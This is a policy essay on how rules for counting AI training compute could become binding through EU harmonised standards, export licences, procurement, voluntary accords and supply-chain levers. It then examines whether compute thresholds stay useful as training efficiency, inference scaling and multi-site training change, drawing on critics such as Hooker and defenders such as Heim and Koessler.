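A technical standard is voluntary until a law, contract or licence refers to it. In the EU, the strongest form of legal reference is the harmonised standard. The European Commission asks CEN and CENELEC to write it, and their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts it. After publication, the Commission checks whether the standard accurately reflects the law and, if so, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. Companies that follow a listed standard gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities assume they meet the legal requirements it covers. Companies may use another method, but they then have to show that it meets those requirements.

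The process is slow. The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023, and in October 2025 CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced emergency measures to finish them by the last quarter of 2026, three and a half years after the request. One of them, on quality management, was adopted on 12 July 2026 and took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Harmonised standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Companies gain the presumption of conformity when the standard is listed in the Official Journal, not when it is adopted or takes effect.

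The AI Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice until a harmonised standard exists. The *Model Documentation Form* is part of that code, so it already serves part of the purpose of a standard. If the standards bodies refuse a request, miss the deadline or deliver an inadequate standard, the Commission can write "common specifications" itself. Following these also gives a presumption of conformity, and a provider that departs from them has to justify its alternative.

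Common specifications would be a slow way to settle the counting rules, because the Commission would first have to request a standard and wait for the request to fail. The Commission can act sooner by adopting the delegated act on measurement methods that the AI Act already permits.

A legislature outside the EU could name a standard directly in its definition of training compute. It would have to choose between a fixed edition and whatever edition is current. A fixed edition becomes outdated, but automatically adopting each new edition lets a committee of engineers change which companies the law covers. For a rule on how to count compute, a fixed edition with a deadline for the regulator to review it seems safer.

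### Export licences and purchasing

A government can make a standard a condition of an export licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security did something similar in January 2026, when it required independent laboratories to test H200-class chips before they could go to China. The bureau needed no new law for this. Licence conditions can also bind foreign buyers whom American regulators could not otherwise reach.

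However, licence conditions don't reach chips that stay in the United States, and foreign buyers can refuse the terms and buy elsewhere. They are also a poor substitute for a technical standard that nobody has written. TPP, for example, has no test method, and the IEEE benchmark for servers wouldn't provide one because it measures what a system achieves in practice.

Large customers can impose a standard by refusing to buy anything that doesn't meet it. The US government already uses its purchasing power in AI policy. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists procurement arrangements among agencies' responses to the White House's July 2025 plan. An agency that rents AI computing power could require the supplier to keep standard job logs. Buyers of accelerators are in a weaker position because there are so few suppliers, as the Foundation for American Innovation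 points out. If Nvidia doesn't offer a secure compute meter, a customer who insists on one may have nothing to buy.

The largest cloud companies have more influence, since they buy in huge quantities and some design their own accelerators. But several of them also train frontier models, so they would be demanding a meter that reports on them. Governments are more likely to ask for one.

### Voluntary commitments in 2026

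Companies can also adopt a standard by promising to follow it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on what models can do, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports.

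The accord creates no new legal duties, and none of the four layers mentions training compute. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the accord names no common auditor or testing method. Six auditors could therefore use six methods and produce reports that nobody could compare. But the companies agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a passage saying that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

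Those meetings are an opportunity for a compute standard because Nvidia, which knows what its chips can record, will attend with five companies that train models. The signatories could start by agreeing on one format for job logs and sharing that format with the external auditors. This would cost little and reveal nothing to competitors.

Earlier in September, Anthropic committed to embedding outside evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An embedded evaluator could check compute much better than an occasional auditor, by comparing a run's logs with the cluster's capacity during the run. To allow this, the pledges would need to include access to those logs as well as to the models.

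Voluntary arrangements can't spread if outsiders don't know what they contain. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary government review of frontier models before release, less than two weeks after postponing a ceremony over his doubts about a similar policy. The framework for these reviews was still confidential on 9 September, when Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked the president to publish it. Companies outside the programme therefore couldn't copy the framework, and other governments couldn't refer to it in their own rules.

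### The supply chain as a lever

A requirement spreads fastest where few companies have to adopt it. Nvidia designs most of the accelerators that AI developers use, and AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the rest outside China. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates nearly all of these processors and packages many of them with their memory. Three firms (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make almost all the high-bandwidth memory, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines. More companies assemble the finished servers.

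Each stage is suited to a different requirement. Only the designer can add a meter to the circuits or specify which counters the firmware protects. The fabricator can't easily judge whether a meter works but knows how many chips it has made. A standard wafer, the silicon disc on which factories print chips, has room for about 63 dies the size of the H100's. A million such chips take at least 16,000 wafers, and more if some dies are defective. If a registry listed only 700,000 chips from a factory that had processed 16,000 wafers, an inspector would want to check whether the factory's defect records explained the shortfall. The server assembler knows which chips went into each machine and who ordered the machine, so the assembler is the best source for the first entry in a chip registry.

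Chinese-made chips limit what a requirement imposed through Nvidia or TSMC can achieve. Huawei designs accelerators that SMIC, a Chinese manufacturer, can make without ASML's most advanced machines, and neither company would have to follow such a requirement. More intrusive requirements would also give buyers in other countries more reason to consider Chinese chips. Smuggled Nvidia chips would still contain any circuits Nvidia had built into them, but no regulator would see the readings without the owner's cooperation.

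Chinese companies help write ISO/IEC and ITU standards, so those bodies can reach them in a way that American suppliers can't. It makes sense to separate the method of measurement from any requirement to install a meter. China might accept an international method for stating chip performance or counting FLOP, since the method reveals nothing by itself, but reject a compulsory meter.

### A precedent: the Trusted Platform Module

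The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is the best precedent for a security component becoming almost universal. This small chip stores cryptographic keys and can attest to the software a computer started with. According to Wikipedia's *Trusted Platform Module*, each chip has a unique secret key from the factory, so it can identify the machine.

The Trusted Computing Platform Alliance, an industry group, wrote the first specifications for the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). Its *Trusted Platform Module Protection Profile* (2002), which sets out security properties that a laboratory can evaluate a TPM against, carries a 2000 copyright notice naming Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft. These companies made much of the world's computer hardware and its dominant operating system, so they could put the specification into their products without waiting for a government. The Trusted Computing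 Group later took over the work, and ISO and IEC adopted the specification as an international standard in 2009.

Government purchasing came several years after the specification. In March 2006 the US Army bought Dell and Gateway laptops with TPM version 1.2, and Nextgov's *Army requires security hardware for all PCs* (2006) reported that the Army would soon require the chip in all its new computers. The Department of Defense's *Encryption of Sensitive Unclassified Data at Rest on Mobile Computing Devices* (2007) extended the requirement to servers, desktops, laptops and handheld devices throughout the department, "where such technology is available".

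These orders probably did more to keep manufacturers from dropping the TPM than to get them to adopt it. A month after the department's memo, Route Fifty's *Presumed sensitive* (2007) described the chip as already present in virtually all computers sold to companies and governments. The memo can't have caused that in a month, and the Army's rule was only a year older. The Trusted Computing Group's *Enterprise Security* reports that large companies also explicitly required a TPM in their tenders, by which time manufacturers had shipped more than 100 million computers with one.

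Consumer computers had no comparable requirement until Microsoft imposed one through Windows. Windows Vista, released to the public in 2007, could use the TPM for disk encryption but worked without it. From 2016 Microsoft required version 2.0 in most new computers sold with Windows 10, and in 2021 it officially required the chip for Windows 11. The TPM thus took about seven years to reach nearly all business computers and about 21 to become a requirement for the latest version of Windows.

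Computers that had a TPM did not always use it. Many arrived with the chip switched off, and the NSA's *Procurement and Acceptance Testing Guide* (2023) still tells organisations to check that it is enabled and activated on every new machine. The same test compares the machine's parts with a signed list from the manufacturer. Data centres could do this with accelerators on delivery, which would catch substituted chips before anyone registered them. The NSA's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) was still recommending further uses for the TPM nearly two decades after business computers began to include it.

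Users objected to the TPM mainly because they feared losing control of their own computers. If a machine can prove which software it is running, a film company or bank can refuse to serve machines running software it dislikes. Richard Stallman, the founder of the free software movement, called the idea "treacherous computing". Others worried that each chip's unique key would let companies track people. The designers responded by letting owners leave the chip off. In version 1.2, they also added a way to prove that a TPM is genuine without revealing which one it is. The Windows 11 requirement led to a different complaint, that Microsoft was making working computers obsolete.

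The designers of a compute meter couldn't make the same concessions. A meter that the owner can switch off is useless to a regulator, and anonymous signatures would prevent the regulator from adding up the work of particular chips. Buyers of accelerators would therefore have more reason to object than laptop buyers did. But accelerators go to far fewer customers, most of them companies, and one designer dominates the market. Seven years is close to the upper end of Petrie and Aarne's estimate of 3.7 to 7.9 years for getting new circuits into frontier AI clusters.

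### Slow committees and interested experts

Critics often complain that formal standardisation is too slow for AI, but it is hard to speed up. In 2025, CEN and CENELEC cut the number of stages before publication and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Several committee members warned that this could undermine consensus, according to the law firm CMS. Consensus is much of the reason for using a formal body, because companies are more willing to follow a text they had a chance to change.

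A short compute standard could avoid some of the delay. The arithmetic for a dense model fits on a page, while JTC 21 has to cover risk management, data quality and human oversight for every kind of high-risk system. SC 42 could also publish a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full international standard. Regulators could use an industry or NIST draft in the meantime, as long as they set a date to review it.

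Industry influence is harder to deal with, because the people who know how to measure training compute mostly work for the companies that would have to report it. The European Ombudsman has handled a complaint about the transparency of the AI Act standards process and the mix of experts in JTC 21. Small companies have fewer staff to send to meetings. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports on interviews with 23 organisations about how firms, especially small ones, are dealing with the planned standards. Reading the finished standards also costs money. The German standards institute DIN charges at least €154.60 for ISO/IEC's overview of computing devices, a document of about 20 pages.

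Supporters of industry-led standards reply that outsiders would write rules that don't work, and the European Commission's confused footnote on context length lends this some support. They can also argue that companies would only define the unit while governments kept control of the threshold. This argument is weak because a definition can matter as much as a threshold. For instance, leaving synthetic data out of the definition can remove a developer's duty to notify the Commission even if the threshold stays the same.

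Industry and regulators should therefore divide the work according to what each decision affects. Industry engineers are well placed to define peak performance, utilisation and the format of a job log, because mistakes in these definitions are easy to detect and nobody gains much by distorting them. Regulators should decide for themselves which activities count towards the total, after hearing the companies' advice in public. They should also publish the counting rules for free, so that researchers and smaller developers can check whether a reported total follows them.

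## Do compute-based rules stay useful as AI methods change?

Even an accurate compute total is useful to a regulator only while it tracks what models can do. Erben and colleagues, who generally defend compute thresholds, accept that the link between pre-training compute and capability has weakened. Developers now need less training for the same result, add more capability after pre-training, and can divide the work among several sites. The largest runs also keep growing, so more models pass any fixed threshold.

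### Training becomes more efficient

Better data, training methods and model designs reduce the computation needed for a given result. Estimates of how fast this happens differ widely, mainly because they measure different things.

The lowest of the common estimates is a factor of about 3 a year. It comes from Epoch AI researchers' work on 231 language models and is based on loss, a model's error in predicting text. An estimate of about 6 uses scores on tests of practical tasks, so it also includes improvements from later stages of training such as reinforcement learning. Estimates of 16 to 60 a year compare the computation used for the first model to reach some capability with the much smaller amount another developer needs to match it later. The later developer knows that the result is possible and can often train on the earlier model's outputs.

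The table applies each rate for two years to a capability that originally took 10^25 FLOP. The last column uses 758 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation, roughly what a restricted company can rent under the US remote-access rule.

| Efficiency gain per year | Gain over two years | Computation needed after two years (FLOP) | Time on 758 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 9 times | 1.1 × 10^24 | 43 days |
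| 6 times | 36 times | 2.8 × 10^23 | 11 days |
| 16 times | 256 times | 3.9 × 10^22 | 1.5 days |
| 60 times | 3,600 times | 2.8 × 10^21 | Under 3 hours |

The last two rows are hard to take literally. A model trained that briefly might match the older one on the same tests but would probably know far less about everything else. We also can't use catch-up rates to predict how much better a new 10^25 FLOP model will be, because a developer at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from. The lower rates apply both to matching an older model with less compute and to training a better model with the same compute. After two years, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would match one that previously needed between 9 × 10^25 and 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

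Whether this undermines a fixed threshold depends on its purpose. To catch every model with a particular dangerous skill, a regulator would have to lower it by a factor of 9 to 36 every two years, and perhaps by much more. If the aim is to find the most advanced models, the regulator can largely ignore efficiency, because the leading developers use the better methods too and have so far put the savings into larger runs. Erben and colleagues favour the second aim and suggest covering the 10 to 20 most advanced models.

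Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, add that a threshold should fall no faster than efficiency improves, and may need to fall more slowly. Society may learn to defend itself against a capability by the time it becomes cheap to develop. A lower threshold would also cover start-ups and universities, which would find it harder to comply. These are good reasons not to lower the threshold automatically, but a capability that helps someone build a weapon doesn't become harmless because a stronger model exists. Erben and colleagues would deal with the spread of such capabilities mainly through other rules. Governments can use a compute threshold as early warning of a possible new capability, but it is a poor way to contain that capability afterwards.

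### More models cross a fixed line

In July 2024 Heim and Koessler knew of only one model available in the EU that was officially reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2. Outside estimates also put GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Inflection-2.5 above that threshold, and there may have been a few more. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. If about ten models had exceeded 10^25 FLOP by July 2024, the number would grow more than sixteenfold in four and a half years.

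Forecasts of how many models will exceed a compute threshold are very uncertain. Erben and colleagues projected the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at three dates between August 2025 and August 2026, and their ranges across all three dates ran from 25 to 2,007. The European Commission's public list of models with systemic risk could eventually replace these estimates with a count, at least for models on the European market.

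Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one captures older models that probably don't pose systemic risk, and regulators have limited staff to assess them. But training compute is growing four- to fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase in the threshold would offset only 17 to 20 months of growth. Under the 2028 forecast, raising the threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 would remove only about half of the covered models.

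### Capability added after pre-training

Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after pre-training can raise a model's performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP could perform like one trained with 10^25. They nevertheless advised regulators to count only pre-training compute, partly because, in the language models they knew of, fine-tuning usually took about 1 per cent as much compute as pre-training and never more than about 14 per cent.

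That advice is out of date. DeepSeek's R1 exceeded that share, and the later study by Erben and colleagues, which Heim co-wrote, counts reinforcement learning. Regulators can deal with reinforcement learning and distillation at least partly by changing what they count in the total. This doesn't work for computation done when the model is used, because most of it happens after the developer has reported the total, and often at a customer's request.

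A model can use more computation on a question by reasoning for longer before it answers, or by producing many answers and choosing the best. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) reproduces a chart from ARC Prize, an organisation that tests AI reasoning, in which results kept improving as this computation rose 10,000-fold. The gain depends on the model, and one at the level of GPT-4 might not be able to use 100,000 times as much computation well without substantial further research.

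Adding inference to the training total would not solve the problem, because the inference total would mostly measure how popular the model was. For a model with 100 billion active parameters, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10^14 FLOP. If the model gives a billion such answers a day, it will use 10^25 FLOP in 50 days, although no single answer is better than before. Answering one difficult question with 10,000 times as much compute as a 1,000-token answer takes only 2 × 10^18 FLOP, which one H100 could perform in about an hour and a half at 40 per cent utilisation.

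*Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* considers keeping the threshold at 10^26 FLOP of pre-training and adding a lower one for some systems. The lower threshold could apply to models trained to reason at length. This seems workable because developers know how they trained a model but can't know how much computation each future user will buy.

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) reviews how three sets of rules treat inference: the EU's AI Act, the revoked Executive Order 14110 and the United Kingdom's non-statutory approach. All three base their thresholds on training, and Ansari finds that none places a duty on inference. The review doesn't cover California or New York. Some of the AI Act's duties do, however, continue after training. The provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents and keep managing the model's risks, which arise largely from use. But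 no amount of inference can trigger these duties for a model below the threshold. Some hardware rules also affect inference. The US limit on remote access to computing power, for example, applies whether the customer trains models or runs them.

Ansari lists 20 ways to govern models in use and finds that some commercial technology already exists for 15 of them. None would work adequately against a government that ran the model itself and had the resources to deceive inspectors. Cloud companies could check the identity of customers who use large amounts of inference, but they would have to deal with huge numbers of small, automated requests instead of a few long training jobs. Monitoring individual requests would also intrude much more on users' privacy than recording the size of a training run.

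### Training across many sites

Developers can already train a large model in more than one building. Google says it used several data centres for Gemini Ultra, one of the first models that outsiders estimated to be above 10^25 FLOP. Google owned those sites and the fast network that linked them. Training runs over the ordinary internet have been much smaller. In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used chips on three continents to train INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on about a trillion tokens. By the architecture method that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a hundredth of the EU threshold.

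A threshold on a model's total compute applies however many sites the developer uses, but a developer can more easily avoid rules about single clusters by splitting training across sites. The law firm Fenwick notes in *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* that Executive Order 14110 required reports on single data centres with fast internal networks. Two sites that each fell just below the limit would therefore not have been covered by this requirement, even if they were used together to train one model.

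Checks on cloud customers have the same weakness. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that proposed checks generally used compute thresholds to spare ordinary customers. California's vetoed SB 1047, for example, would have required checks when a customer used enough computing resources to train a covered model. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 32,500 H100s for 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation. If ten unconnected companies each supplied a tenth of the compute, each would see a run of only 10^25 FLOP.

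Distributed training therefore makes a run's total compute harder to check, though the total remains largely meaningful. An inspector can still re-run part of a declared run without visiting every site, but an undeclared run spread over small sites would be much harder to detect.

### Hooker's critique and the case for a first filter

Hooker (2024) makes the most thorough case against these rules in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. She argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly to support a fixed threshold, and that no government has explained why it chose 10^25 or 10^26. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities will appear at which scale. For example, one model soon exceeded the executive order's lower threshold for biological models sixfold without clearly posing more risk than earlier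 models.

She also points out that a total number of operations does not measure much of what makes a model dangerous. Two models can have the same total even if only one has had safety training. A product may combine several models, each below the threshold, or give a model access to tools and current information. A single figure also affects different kinds of model unequally. Models that serve many languages tend to need more computation than models for one, so a threshold could penalise developers for including more languages.

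Her evidence on small models is less convincing than it looks. She notes that Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. But training computation also depends on the amount of data. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon on about 3.5 trillion, so the architecture method gives 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP for Llama and 3.8 × 10^24 for Falcon. The better model used about a fifth of the computation, which still supports her argument, but the gap is much smaller than the parameter counts suggest.

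Heim and Koessler reply that compute should serve as an initial filter, not as a measure of risk. Crossing the threshold would lead to notification and closer examination, and test results would then help decide which safeguards the developer needs. Most rules on AI would not depend on compute. They accept that other measures track risk better but say these are harder to obtain or arrive too late. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* adds that the most advanced language models have consistently been those trained with the most compute. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari disputes that training compute determines capability at the frontier but would also keep thresholds as a first screen.

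The defence of compute thresholds as a filter works better for false alarms than for misses. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that if a threshold only requires developers to register a model, the main drawback of setting it too low is unnecessary paperwork. But nobody examines a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The EU partly addresses this by letting the Commission classify models on other grounds, such as their capabilities or number of users. Fenwick observes that this could cover a small model that learned from a larger one, though the Commission would first have to notice it.

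Hooker's critique is also stronger where crossing a threshold triggers more than an inquiry. Under the AI Act, crossing the threshold brings duties to reduce risks and protect the model against theft. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that this may go beyond the role they have in mind for thresholds, and they want codes of practice to specify which safeguards apply when.

The defenders' agreement is weaker evidence than the number of publications suggests, because Heim co-wrote the paper with Koessler, the study by Erben and colleagues, and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which also calls for a filter and a way to update it. The critics also have overlapping interests. Hooker led the research arm of Cohere, an AI developer, and Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* draws on her essay to recommend alternative measures, thresholds that change over time, and clearer counting rules.

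### Revising the figure

The European Commission can change the AI Act's compute threshold without a new law. Article 51(3) requires it to amend the threshold by delegated act when necessary "to reflect the state of the art", and to add benchmarks and other indicators. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons for a change, but doesn't specify whether to raise or lower the threshold. Better algorithms could justify lowering it, while more efficient hardware could justify raising it because larger runs become affordable.

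Heim and Koessler think the Act is meant to cover a changing group of models, because it defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. On that reading, the threshold should rise with the frontier. If it rose four- to fivefold a year from 10^25 FLOP in July 2024, it would reach between 5 × 10^27 and 1.4 × 10^28 FLOP by the end of 2028.

Erben and colleagues propose a method for the JRC in which the regulator sets a compute threshold, starting with the number of models it wants to cover and has the staff to assess. It then projects how much training compute will grow before the next review. If compute grows fourfold a year and reviews take place every six months, the regulator would have to allow for a doubling. It would also check the results of earlier assessments. If models above the threshold repeatedly turn out to pose little risk, the threshold is probably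 too low.

Erben and colleagues are inconsistent about who should review the threshold and how often. In their summary they recommend reviews twice a year, but in the main text they lean towards continuous assessment by a permanent expert body. The two could be combined, with experts monitoring developments throughout the year and the Commission changing the threshold only on fixed dates. Without fixed dates, a developer's duties could change in the middle of a training run, which takes roughly two to six months. Erben and colleagues sensibly suggest publishing a projected range for future thresholds.

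A formula could update the threshold automatically, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the compute used in the largest known run. If that run took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25. But a single run ten times larger would raise the threshold to 5 × 10^26 and exempt most other models, although they would be no safer than before. The largest run may also be secret, and its developer could influence everyone's duties by choosing when to disclose it.

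Hooker prefers to set the threshold at a percentile of the models released each year. This depends less on one company but requires a clear rule about which models to count. The top 1 per cent of 1,000 models is 10. If developers released another 4,000 small models, the top 1 per cent would be 50, even if the most advanced models had not changed.

Regulators could also adjust each run's total for efficiency, a measure known as effective compute. If methods had become three times as efficient since a base year, a run of 10^25 FLOP would count as 3 × 10^25. This keeps the threshold closer to a fixed level of capability, but the regulator would have to choose an efficiency estimate. After two years, the same run would count as 9 × 10^25 at the lowest common estimate of the rate of improvement and 3.6 × 10^26 at the next lowest. Erben and colleagues say that testing efficiency at the scale of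 frontier models is prohibitively expensive, so it would be hard to settle which estimate is right.

### Capability tests and duties by developer

Bommasani and colleagues advise governments to prepare to replace a metric as well as update its value. Capability tests are the obvious addition because they can catch a small model that performs unusually well. Hooker would combine several measures in a risk index, but someone would have to decide how to weight them, and a model with one very dangerous skill could still get a moderate overall score. It would be safer to examine a model further if it has either a high compute total or a high score on a test of dangerous skills.

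Tests can't replace the compute total altogether, because a developer can't test a model before training it. Someone also has to decide which of the many smaller models to test. A regulator could start with models that have many users, or whose developers report using outputs from a much stronger model.

Duties could also apply to the developer as a whole instead of to each model. California already does this in part by requiring large frontier developers to report on the risks of using their models internally. A company-wide duty to manage risks could cover a large model, the smaller ones that learn from it, and the computation used to run them all. Regulators would also have fewer disputes about which experiment belongs to which model.

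This approach still needs a way to decide which developers it covers. A revenue threshold would miss a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. A threshold for the total computation a company uses in a year would cover that laboratory, and auditors could check the reported figure against total chip-hours. A threshold of 10^27 FLOP a year, for example, would cover a company that ran about 80,000 H100s all year at 40 per cent utilisation. It would also cover companies that only run other developers' models for many customers, so they would need an exemption or lighter duties. It would miss a small company that used little computation to make someone else's open model dangerous, and only a test of the resulting model is likely to reveal that danger.
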